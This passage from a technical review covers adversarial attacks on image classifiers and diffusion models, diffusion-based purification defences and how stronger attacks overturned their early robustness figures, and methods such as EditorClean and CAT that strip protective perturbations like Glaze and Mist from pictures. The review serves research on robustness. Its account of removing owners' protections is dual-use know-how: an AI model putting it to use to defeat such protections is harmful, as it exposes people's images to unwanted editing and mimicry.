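Collins and colleagues think attacks like *AdvDiff* mostly hide an ordinary perturbation inside a generated image. They compared images made with and without the adversarial gradient and found minimal differences. Such a perturbation exploits the weaknesses of one classifier, which would explain why it often fails against others.

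Their method, NatADiff, adds visible features of the wrong class instead. Photographs that many classifiers get wrong often contain misleading context. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the ocean, for example, may misjudge a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore steers part of the way towards images that contain both classes. In this report's notation, its noise prediction is

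$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_u+(1-m)\,w\,(\varepsilon_y-\varepsilon_u)+m\,w'(\varepsilon_{\text{both}}-\varepsilon_u)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g$$

The prediction $\varepsilon_y$ uses a prompt such as "burger", and $\varepsilon_{\text{both}}$ uses "banana and burger". The second guidance scale $w'$ applies to the combined prompt, and $m=0.2$ sets how much that prompt contributes. Collins and colleagues call this adversarial boundary guidance because it moves the image towards the boundary between the classes.

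The last term contains the classifier's gradient $g$. NatADiff averages this gradient over several transformations of the implied clean image, as Shen and colleagues do, and scales it to length 1, so the size of the push depends on $s$ and the noise level, however steep the classifier is. The push starts only at $t=700$. The sampler also repeatedly adds noise back and denoises again, so the diffusion model can repair damage.

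Collins and colleagues ran both NatADiff and *AdvDiff*'s guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 2,000 images in each NatADiff run. PGD and DiffAttack altered existing photographs instead. The attacks in the table used gradients from a ResNet-50. The middle column gives the average success rate against eight other classifiers, and FID compares the images with ImageNet's validation photographs.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Eight other classifiers | FID |
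|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 |
| *AdvDiff*'s guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |

All these attacks usually fool the classifier whose gradients they use, but NatADiff transfers much better to other classifiers. When the target class is similar to the true one, its FID is also close to that of AdvDiff's guidance, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from worse images. But when NatADiff used gradients from a large vision transformer, ViT-H, and targeted random classes, its FID rose to 88.0, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artefacts inflated the success rate.

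The transfer rates are hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, the clean baseline consists of real photographs, which the classifiers got wrong about 6% of the time. Stable Diffusion's unattacked images may be misclassified much more often, for example when a class name has two meanings. When *AdvDiff* guided sampling with gradients from ViT-H and random wrong classes as targets, the images fooled each of the eight other classifiers 32% to 36% of the time, regardless of design. Such uniform rates suggest that many of those images would have been misclassified without an attack. Second, an image that shows a banana beside a burger counts as a successful attack if the classifier labels it "banana", although that label is hardly wrong.

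### Raising each scale in an attack

A larger $s$ makes the wrong class more likely and eventually damages the image, but NatADiff's results can't show how fast this happens. The algorithm raises both $s$ and $m$ after each failed attempt, so the images with the largest $s$ are also the hardest cases. Their quality may be poor because $s$ is large or because the case is hard. A fair comparison would generate every image at every value of $s$ from the same starting noise, with $w$ and $m$ fixed.

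The effect of $w$ depends on what the classifier's gradient has added to the image. If the gradient adds visible banana features to a burger, a higher $w$ should pull the image back towards the burger prompt. If it adds an invisible pattern, the predictions with and without the prompt may change by almost the same amount, so raising $w$ would do little to remove the pattern. It follows from the one-step formula that *AdvDiff*'s hidden perturbations should withstand a high $w$ better than NatADiff's visible features if $w'$ stays the same.

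DiffAttack tests the classifier-free guidance scale $w$ directly, though for a different kind of attack. It changes the latent of a source photograph while keeping the reconstruction close to the original. Raising $w$ made the attack transfer better to other classifiers but also made its changes easier to see. A higher $w$ may cause both effects simply by making the change to the picture larger. Comparing values of $w$ at equal visible change, for example at the same LPIPS distance from the source photograph, would show whether raising $w$ also makes the attack more efficient.

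## Adding noise to remove a perturbation

PDM-Pure adds noise to protected pictures and then denoises them, a method that began as a defence for image classifiers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as DiffPure. Most later work on diffusion purification also concerns classifiers, where success is easy to measure by robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

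### How DiffPure works

DiffPure adds noise to the attacked picture $x+\delta$ up to step $t^*$, then runs a pixel-space diffusion model from $t^*$ down to 0, with a little fresh noise at each step. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The main setting is $t^*$, which corresponds to edit strength. Neither network needs retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know what kind of attack to expect. The denoiser takes no prompt, so there is no guidance scale $w$.

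For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^*=100$ on a 1,000-step schedule. At that point the picture keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. A change of 8/255 in a colour value is then less than a fifth of that standard deviation.

They proved two theorems about the choice of $t^*$. According to the first, the distributions of clean and attacked pictures become more alike as both receive more noise, which favours a large $t^*$. The second limits how far the purified picture $\hat x$ can be from the clean one. With high probability,

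$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\le\lVert\delta\rVert+C_1\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}}+\frac{C_2}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$$

where $C_1$ depends mainly on the number of pixel values and $C_2$ on the largest size of the score. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, because more noise destroys more content. The perturbation stays in the bound at full size, so this theorem describes only the cost of adding noise and not the benefit.

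Neither theorem shows that 100 steps of noise are enough for a particular picture. As with the pixel-space editing models, noise alone doesn't hide a coordinated pattern. A pattern that uses the full budget still shifts a CIFAR-10 picture by about 10 standard deviations. The denoiser therefore has to remove the pattern.

Experiments confirm the trade-off. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests, raising $t^*$ from 75 to 100 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 91.0% to 89.0%. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied $t^*$ from 30 to 300. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about $t^*=200$ and then fell. The best value also depends on the task. Nie and colleagues used 400 to 500 steps for photographs of faces, where the classifier only had to detect eyeglasses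 and the attack budget was 16/255.

### Why the early results were too high

In the original tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best classifier of the same size adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.2%. The tests rightly assumed an attacker who knows the defence, but the attack was too weak.

Such an attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through the whole denoising run, and storing every step to compute it takes too much memory. A common shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The gradient would be exact with a perfect solver, but numerical errors can make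 it too inaccurate for an effective attack.

The purifier's randomness also makes attacks harder, because each run gives a different gradient. Attackers handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several runs before changing the image.

Lee and Kim separated these causes by attacking DiffPure in several ways. To get more direct gradients, they shortened the denoising run enough to backpropagate through it.

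| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, direct gradients | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, direct gradients | 46.8% |

Replacing the adjoint gradients with direct ones lowered robust accuracy by 27.5 percentage points under the same attack. With direct gradients, PGD lowered accuracy by 16.8 points more than AutoAttack, which is not well suited to defences that use randomness.

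Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, got a similar result without shortening the run. They used gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, and took 200 attack steps with gradients averaged over 10 runs. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, robust accuracy dropped from 71.29% to 44.53% when they limited the change to each pixel, but only from 80.60% to 75.59% when they limited the total length of the perturbation to 0.5. The original evaluation therefore overestimated robustness much more for attacks with the per-pixel limit.

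Chen and colleagues noticed that part of the perturbation survived purification and fooled the classifier, although the attacks did not make the diffusion model draw a different kind of object. This suggests putting an adversarially trained classifier after the purifier, which had helped in Nie and colleagues' tests. But Lee and Kim, using a stronger attack, found that purification made adversarially trained classifiers less robust. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.0% alone, 58.2% after purification with $t^*=100$, and 53.0% with $t^*=200$.

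They had more success with repeated purification. Their method goes through eight rounds, adding 30 steps of noise in each of the first four, 50 in the next two and 125 in the last two, and combines ten such runs. It reached 55.8% on CIFAR-10, still below the 66.0% of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in their comparison.

### Randomness that the attacker doesn't know

Even with exact gradients, EOT finds a perturbation that works well on average, whereas the test uses one new draw of noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that this mismatch protects the classifier more than any washing out of the perturbation does. There was already a hint of this in Nie and colleagues' results, where robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they replaced the random sampler with a deterministic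 one at the same $t^*$.

To test the argument, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use. Once the attacker knows the noise, adding it only fades the picture and adds a fixed pattern, so any remaining robustness must come from the denoiser. They compared a DDPM purifier, which adds noise at the start and throughout denoising, with a DDIM purifier, which adds it only at the start. An attacker who knew the starting noise could defeat the DDIM purifier almost completely. The DDPM purifier kept much of its robustness in that test and lost most of it only when the attacker also knew the later noise.

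Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, fixed the random seeds so that the attack and the test used the same noise, then measured how much robustness remained. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with $t^*=100$ and a budget of 8/255.

| Noise used in the attack and the test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| New noise each time, PGD | 71.9% |
| New noise each time, PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
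| One fixed draw for the attack, another for the test | 77.4% |
| The same fixed draw for both | 23.7% |

Accuracy on clean pictures was about 86% with or without fixed noise. An undefended classifier scores about 0% against this kind of attack, so the purifier itself contributes roughly 24 points. The true figure may be lower, because Liu and Wei used only 40 attack steps. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, fixing the noise reduced robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. Liu and Wei could use only BPDA there, which had greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10.

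They also tested whether purification returns a picture to its clean version. It moved the attacked pictures further away: their average distance from the clean ones rose from 1.08 to 3.65. The purifier replaces fine detail with new detail, and most of the variation in its output comes from the random noise, which contributed about 170 times as much variance as small changes to the input.

When the noise stays fixed, however, the purifier brings similar inputs closer together. Liu and Wei describe this with a compression rate. If $f_\xi$ is the purifier with a fixed set of random numbers $\xi$, the rate is

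$$\frac{\lVert f_\xi(x+\delta)-f_\xi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

A rate of 0.2 means the purifier shrinks the difference between two inputs to a fifth of its size. The next table gives the rate for random perturbations, together with robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise.

| $t^*$ | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
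| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% |

Across several samplers and settings, a lower rate was associated with higher robustness. Liu and Wei therefore propose the rate as a quick test that needs no gradients. It probably works better for comparing purifiers than for judging how much of an attack they remove, because attackers can find the few directions in which compression fails. At $t^*=100$, perturbations that fooled the classifier had an average rate of 0.99, so the purifier hardly shrank them.

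Adding noise at the start may not help against an attacker who knows about it. When Liu and Wei skipped that stage and ran only the denoiser, robust accuracy at 100 steps rose from 23.7% to 34.9%.

Hidden randomness still helps if the attacker gets one try and can't predict the seed. It helps less when the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. An attack that works for one draw in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Voting over many draws makes the output steadier, but Lee and Kim found that this mainly improved accuracy on clean pictures and left robust accuracy about the same.

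### Perturbations early in denoising

*When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* (ICML 2026) examined how a perturbation develops during denoising by running the purifier on clean and attacked versions of a picture with the same noise. The two versions moved apart in the early steps and partly came back together near the end. The researchers also injected perturbations at chosen steps, and earlier ones tended to change the final picture more.

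A purifier therefore doesn't weaken a perturbation at every step. For a single Gaussian cluster with variance below 1, a deterministic sampler shrinks early perturbations more than late ones. The opposite result here suggests that some directions in real images expand during denoising, as the theory of sampling flows predicts.

Saidi and Zhou had seemed to find the reverse, since late perturbations had more effect in their image-generation experiments. The two results may be compatible, because purifiers skip the noisiest steps. With $t^*=100$ on a schedule of 1,000 steps, even an "early" step in purification comes in the last tenth of a full generation run.

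Damping the early steps changed the balance between preserving clean pictures and recovering attacked ones. It didn't remove the trade-off.

### Pulling the result towards the attacked picture

Guided purification tries to avoid the loss of content by using the input as a reference. The attacked picture still looks almost exactly like the clean one, so a purifier that stays close to it should preserve the subject. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, introduced this method as GDMP. After each ordinary denoising step, GDMP moves the picture towards the input:

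$$x_{t-1}=\mu_t-\rho_t\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}D\big(x_t,\,x_t^{\text{att}}\big)+\sigma_t n$$

Here $x_t^{\text{att}}$ is the attacked picture with noise added up to step $t$, and $D$ measures the difference between the two pictures, using either mean squared error or negative SSIM. The scale $\rho_t$ sets the strength of the pull. It differs from both $w$ and $s$ because it involves neither a prompt nor a classifier.

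If $\rho_t$ is too low, the purifier may lose the subject. If it is too high, the purifier restores the perturbation together with the content. The right strength also depends on the step, because at noisy steps the noise covers more of the perturbation. GDMP therefore uses the schedule

$$\rho_t=a\,\frac{3\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\eta\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The numerator is three standard deviations of the noise, which covers nearly all of its values. The denominator is the largest change the perturbation can still make to a colour value after fading. The constant $a$ depends on the image size and the choice of $D$, and must be tuned by experiment.

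On the DDPM schedule, $\rho_t$ falls by a factor of about four from $t=50$ to $t=10$. The pull weakens by a factor of about 15, because $\sigma_t^2$ also falls. In practice, a defender would have to guess the attacker's budget $\eta$, which appears in the formula.

Guidance had little effect in the original tests. Against attackers who didn't know about the purifier, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.7% without guidance and 90.1% with guidance based on either mean squared error or SSIM. Lee and Kim then repeated the comparison with attackers who knew about the purifier.

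| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved accuracy on clean images but sharply reduced robustness. Evaluation with BPDA didn't reveal this drop at all because BPDA ignores the gradient through the guidance term. The table compares two kinds of guidance with none, without varying $\rho_t$, so it doesn't show whether weaker guidance could keep some of the accuracy gain with a smaller loss of robustness.

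The formula suggests why robustness fell. Suppose $D$ is the mean squared error over $N$ colour values. Each guided step then adds back

$$\frac{2}{N}\,\rho_t\,\sigma_t^2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\delta=\frac{6a}{N}\,\sigma_t^2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{\delta}{\eta}$$

The schedule keeps each addition from guidance small, but the additions all point in the direction of $\delta$, so they build up, whereas fresh noise partly cancels from step to step. This derivation covers only the guidance term, and the denoiser may remove some of what guidance adds.

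Despite these results, *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) observed that guided purification still lacked basic evaluations and recommended settings.

### Guidance from a classifier

The attacked picture would be a better reference if the purifier could ignore the perturbation in it. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried to achieve this by comparing the outputs of an adversarially trained classifier, $f_\phi$, instead of comparing pixels:

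$$x_{t-1}=\mu_t+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\Big[\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)-D\big(f_\phi(x+\delta),f_\phi(x_t)\big)\Big]+\sigma_t n$$

They trained the classifier on two goals at once. It had to label clean pictures correctly, and its outputs for a clean picture and an attacked version had to be as similar as possible:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\phi(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\delta}D\big(f_\phi(x),f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

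They set $\lambda=6$ and used a classifier guidance scale of $s=1$. If training succeeds, matching the attacked picture's outputs should preserve its content without restoring the perturbation. The diffusion model itself needs no retraining. (Another approach is to train the purifier adversarially.)

The table compares this method with others on CIFAR-10, using PGD with EOT, a budget of 8/255 and a classifier of the same size. The last row uses an adversarially trained classifier with no purifier.

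| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's repeated purification | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| Adversarially trained guidance | 90.4% | 64.1% |
| Adversarially trained classifier alone | 87.5% | 66.0% |

Adversarially trained guidance improved considerably on DiffPure without reducing clean accuracy, but it did slightly worse than the adversarially trained classifier alone. Under AutoAttack, however, the guided purifier did better, with 78.1% against the classifier's 63.4%. When each defence is judged by the attack that was more effective against it, the two are almost equal, at 64.1% for the guided purifier and 63.4% for the classifier.

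Much of the improvement may therefore come from the guiding classifier's own robustness. Labeling the pictures directly with that classifier would show how much purification adds. Repeating the test with known noise would also help, because Lin and colleagues' figures still include the protection from hidden randomness.

Their comparison makes GDMP's effect on clean accuracy look larger than it was. It pairs the 93.5% clean accuracy from the original GDMP paper with the 24.1% robust accuracy from Lee and Kim, who measured 90.0% clean accuracy in the same experiment.

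A simpler option is to use the classifier that the purifier is meant to protect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, call their version COUP. It skips the initial noise and adds a term to the score at each denoising step:

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+s\,\nabla_x\log\max_y p(y\mid x)$$

This term makes the classifier more confident in whichever label currently seems most likely. It is meant to keep the picture away from the boundary between classes, where a small random change could alter the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that, in a one-dimensional model, such a push makes a sample less likely to cross the boundary.

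Their proof doesn't cover the most important case, in which an attack has already moved the picture to the wrong side of the boundary. There, increasing the classifier's confidence reinforces the wrong label. COUP therefore works only if the denoiser brings the picture back across the boundary before the guidance has much effect.

On CIFAR-10, COUP had a robust accuracy of 73.1% under AutoAttack, and DiffPure had 70.6%. These tests used adjoint gradients, as DiffPure's original evaluation did, so both figures are probably much too high. COUP's advantage also may not carry over to other data. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes, Lin and colleagues list 40.6% for COUP and 42.2% for DiffPure.

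Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend a larger $s$ when the classifier is more accurate. This is reasonable only if the classifier's gradients are also reliable. The rippled classifier of Sahu and colleagues was almost perfectly accurate, but its gradients were unreliable.

### Purifying protected pictures

Anyone who purifies a picture with a protective perturbation has the advantage of acting after the owner has added it. The attacks that defeated DiffPure depended on gradients from the exact purifier, which the owner doesn't have.

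In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this situation on 2,100 editing tasks with six protections, including PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist. They built two purifiers from public models and pictures, without any protected examples. VAE-Trans fine-tunes a latent model's encoder so that protected pictures produce more normal latents. EditorClean adds light Gaussian noise, then has a diffusion transformer reconstruct the picture according to an instruction.

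The two purifiers represent different kinds of mismatch. VAE-Trans changes the encoder within one family of models, while EditorClean uses a different architecture from the U-Net models for which owners usually compute their perturbations. If a perturbation doesn't work on the new model, it has little effect on the reconstruction and may be missing from the resulting picture. A failed transfer in classification affects only that model, but here it can produce a clean copy that works in every other editor as well.

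EditorClean brought edits of protected pictures much closer to edits of the originals. PSNR rose by 3 to 6 decibels compared with leaving the protection in place, so the mean squared error fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier value. FID fell by 50 to 70%. Compared with earlier purifiers, EditorClean typically raised PSNR by about 2 decibels and lowered FID by a further 30%.

These results agree with those of PDM-Pure, the pixel-space purifier, which also removed similar protections. They don't show that every protection must fail, because none of the owners could prepare for EditorClean. VOID, for example, defeated two latent purifiers that clean pictures for a classifier.

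### Certified guarantees

Every robust accuracy above depends on the attacks that researchers tried, and a stronger one could lower it. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against all perturbations up to a certain size. It labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common label has a probability of at least $p>1/2$. Then no perturbation with a total length below

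$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change which label is most probable, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which keeps $p$ low. A diffusion model can remove the noise before classification. *DensePure* (2022) runs the denoising process several times on each input, classifies every result and takes a majority vote, then uses randomized smoothing to calculate the certified radius.

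The radius is often small compared with the attacks in this section. With colour values from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$ give a radius of 0.64, and $p=0.99$ gives 1.16. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so neither radius covers it. For a 256 × 256 colour picture, changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of almost 7.

Another approach does without a separate classifier. Chen and colleagues built a diffusion classifier from a denoiser that takes class labels. For each label $y$, it adds noise to the picture and measures how well the denoiser predicts that noise:

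$$E_y=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\omega_t\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\big],\qquad p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_y}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k}}$$

The weights $\omega_t$ depend on the step, and the classifier chooses the label with the smallest error. A theoretically perfect denoiser made the classifier resist every attack tested. But that denoiser was also perfect on the test images and their labels, so it had in effect memorised the answers.

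Chen and colleagues' trained diffusion classifier had a robust accuracy of only 35.9% at 8/255. They raised this to 75.7% by first changing the picture, within 8/255 of the input, to lower the denoiser's error without using a label. This took five gradient steps, and they measured the 75.7% with BPDA attacks because exact gradients would have needed too much memory. With one step, exact gradients and BPDA gave almost the same result (69.5% and 69.9%). This agreement is encouraging, but the five-step figure is less certain than their exact-gradient result for DiffPure.

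These percentages are not guarantees. Chen and colleagues published a separate analysis of certified robustness for diffusion classifiers in 2024. Guarantees are possible in principle because averaging a bounded output over Gaussian noise limits how quickly the average can change as the input changes.

Certificates from added noise guarantee a label, but they don't show that a purified picture looks right or keeps its content. They also rely on the proof of randomized smoothing, which assumes that the perturbation doesn't depend on the noise in the sampled copies. An attacker who learns the random seed in advance can violate that assumption, as in the tests with known noise.

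However, the proof makes no assumption about the denoiser's weights, so the guarantee holds if someone has tampered with them. A tampered purifier might clean ordinary attacks but let one hidden pattern through, and a normal robustness test could miss it. The certificate would still rule out such a pattern on a given picture, but only if the pattern were shorter than $R$.

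## Training and sampling changes meant to improve robustness

DiffPure and most other purifiers use an unmodified diffusion model. Developers can also train the model on perturbed inputs or change how the sampler combines its two predictions. Researchers have tested retrained models against attacks, but new guidance rules have mainly aimed to improve ordinary images, so their effect on attacks has so far only been inferred.

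### Adversarial training for a generator

For a classifier, adversarial training aims for invariance, which means that the output should stay the same when an attacker perturbs the picture.

Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, found that invariance is the wrong goal for a denoiser. When they trained one to make the same noise prediction with and without a perturbation, its FID on CIFAR-10 was 356.9, worse than an ordinary model's under any attack they tried. A denoiser has to predict everything that the sampler should remove, so a correct prediction includes the perturbation. Their loss therefore asks the output to change by exactly the right amount:

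$$\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\rVert^2+\lambda_t\,\big\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}},t)-[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta]\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_t^{\text{adv}}=x_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$$

The first term is the ordinary training error. The second term enforces what Briglia and colleagues call equivariance, and its weight $\lambda_t$ is larger when the perturbation is small.

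They describe this as fundamentally different from training a classifier, but that depends on which output one considers. If the noise prediction changes by exactly $\delta$, the changes in the input and the noise prediction cancel in the formula for the implied clean image $\hat x_0$, so equivariance in the predicted noise amounts to invariance in the predicted image. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) emphasises the similarity to classifier training and derives its objective as a general version of the classifier method, which minimises the worst loss within a small radius of each input.

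Perfect equivariance would be useless because, if no perturbation could change the implied clean image, every starting noise would lead to the same picture. Briglia and colleagues therefore vary the size of the perturbation with the noise level. By default, each value of $x_t$ can change by up to $(1-\bar\alpha_t)+8/255$, which is about 1 near pure noise and close to 8/255 when the image is almost clean. A larger limit in the later denoising steps could merge different kinds of image.

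The training procedure finds $\delta$ by starting from a random perturbation and taking one signed gradient step in the direction that changes the noise prediction most. Training takes about 2.5 times as long, but generating an image takes the same time as before.

### Dirty data, attacks and lost detail

Briglia and colleagues' main experiments tested whether adversarial training could help a model learn from noisy data. They added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images, then compared the generated images with clean ones. The table gives FID for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

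| Noise in the training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | LSUN (bedrooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 → 28.7 | 3.5 → 19.8 | 9.9 → 57.1 |
| $\sigma=0.1$ | 58.1 → 24.7 | 54.9 → 14.5 | 53.8 → 44.1 |
| $\sigma=0.2$ | 102.7 → 24.8 | 96.0 → 16.5 | 95.9 → 44.3 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets when the training data was noisy, but with clean data it made FID four to six times higher, an increase that Briglia and colleagues call slight. The adversarially trained models scored better after training on noisy images than on clean ones. This suggests that the method removes fine detail, whether noise or real texture, and the example images do have smoother backgrounds.

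The method probably also reduces diversity somewhat. In experiments with three-dimensional points, the sampling paths clustered more tightly, and Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that the method trades variability for resilience. On clean CIFAR-10, the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable objects and a variety of classes, fell from 8.95 to 7.04. The smoother model also produced fewer near-copies of its training pictures, which helps if those pictures are private.

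Computing the perturbation with a gradient made a large difference. Random perturbations gave an FID of 79.2 on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.1$, worse than ordinary training, and 68.0 with $\sigma=0.2$.

For the attack tests, Briglia and colleagues perturbed the partly denoised image at a chosen share of the 1,000 sampling steps. They designed each perturbation to alter the next step as much as possible.

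| Steps attacked | Ordinary model, one gradient step | Adversarially trained, one gradient step | Ordinary model, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49.8 | 19.3 | 55.7 | 22.7 |
| 50% | 131.7 | 52.0 | 134.5 | 55.8 |
| 75% | 190.4 | 90.7 | 200.3 | 98.1 |
| 100% | 243.4 | 127.7 | 248.1 | 128.6 |

Adversarial training cut FID by about half or more in every row. In the top row, the adversarially trained model unexpectedly had a lower FID under attack than without one (28.7). The perturbation may have restored some of the texture that training had removed.

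The attack also considers only the next denoising step. As with DiffPure, an attack that uses gradients through the whole run might reveal much less robustness. The experiments don't cover perturbed prompts or input images.

The models take no prompt, so they have no guidance scale. If a text-to-image model learned the same behaviour with and without its prompt, a perturbed latent would change $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_u$ by the same amount. By the earlier sensitivity formula, the guidance scale would then not affect the response at that step. The scale would still multiply the effect of a perturbed prompt, which this training does not limit.

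### Training a purifier on attacks that fool a classifier

Liu and colleagues had shown that purifiers rely heavily on hidden randomness, and they also tried to improve the part of the defence that does not depend on it. Their method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), fine-tunes an existing purifier on perturbations that fool a classifier.

ADDT first estimates the clean image in a single step and passes it to the classifier. It then adjusts a pattern for five iterations to raise the classifier's loss. Such a pattern doesn't look like the Gaussian noise that a denoiser expects, so ADDT draws Gaussian values and arranges them in the same rank order as the values in the pattern. The result, $\varepsilon_\delta$, replaces a small part of the ordinary noise:

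$$x_t'=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\varepsilon+\lambda_t\,\varepsilon_\delta\right)$$

The denoiser learns to recover $x_0$ from this mixture. The share $\lambda_t$ never exceeds 0.3 and is only about 0.09 at $t=100$ on the DDPM schedule.

The table gives robust accuracy before and after ADDT, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The stronger attack takes 200 steps instead of 20 and averages 20 gradients per step instead of 10.

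| Purifier and attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, standard attack | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 48.9% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet purifier, standard attack | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet purifier, stronger attack | 35.3% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than one percentage point in both cases. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is convincing, and part of it remained when the attacker knew the purifier's noise, so ADDT does more than make gradients more random. The gain on ImageNet could be chance, because a robust accuracy near 50% measured on 1,024 test pictures has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets may need bigger models and more training data.

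The gain in robustness depended on the type of perturbation used in training. Further training on clean images left the robust accuracy of a smaller DDPM purifier at 47.3%, and training with perturbations based on squared error gave 47.0%. Perturbations that fooled the classifier raised it to 51.5% and also helped protect classifiers that ADDT had not used.

ADDT raised the FID of the model's generated images from 3.2 to 5.2, or to 13.6 without the rank-order step. With that step, image quality fell much less than in the experiments by Briglia and colleagues, probably because ADDT starts from a trained model and mixes in a weak pattern.

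### Repairing the encoder

One way to defeat protective perturbations is to train a model to withstand them. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CAT* (contrastive adversarial training) by adapting the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They present the method as an attack on image protection.

They first looked at why protection works. All nine protections they tested moved the latent further than random noise with the same budget did. They then fine-tuned the model on a single protected picture until it memorised the picture, and it reproduced the distorted latent about as well as a clean one. This agrees with earlier evidence from Xue and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues that the encoder is the weak point.

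CAT adds low-rank adapters to the autoencoder. An adapter is a pair of small trainable matrices whose product adjusts a layer's frozen weights. Training minimises the reconstruction error on the protected pictures themselves:

$$\lVert\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))-(x+\delta)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder. This requires no clean copies and no knowledge of the protection. Despite the name, CAT generates no new attacks during training and compares each picture only with its own reconstruction.

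Peng and colleagues then used DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes an image model on a few photographs of one subject. The table gives results for celebrity faces protected with a budget of 16/255. The score is the share of outputs with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the person.

| Protection | No adapter | Decoder only | Encoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
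| AdvDM | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.529 | 0.643 |
| Mist | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.501 | 0.572 |
| Glaze | 0.363 | 0.398 | 0.577 | 0.610 |
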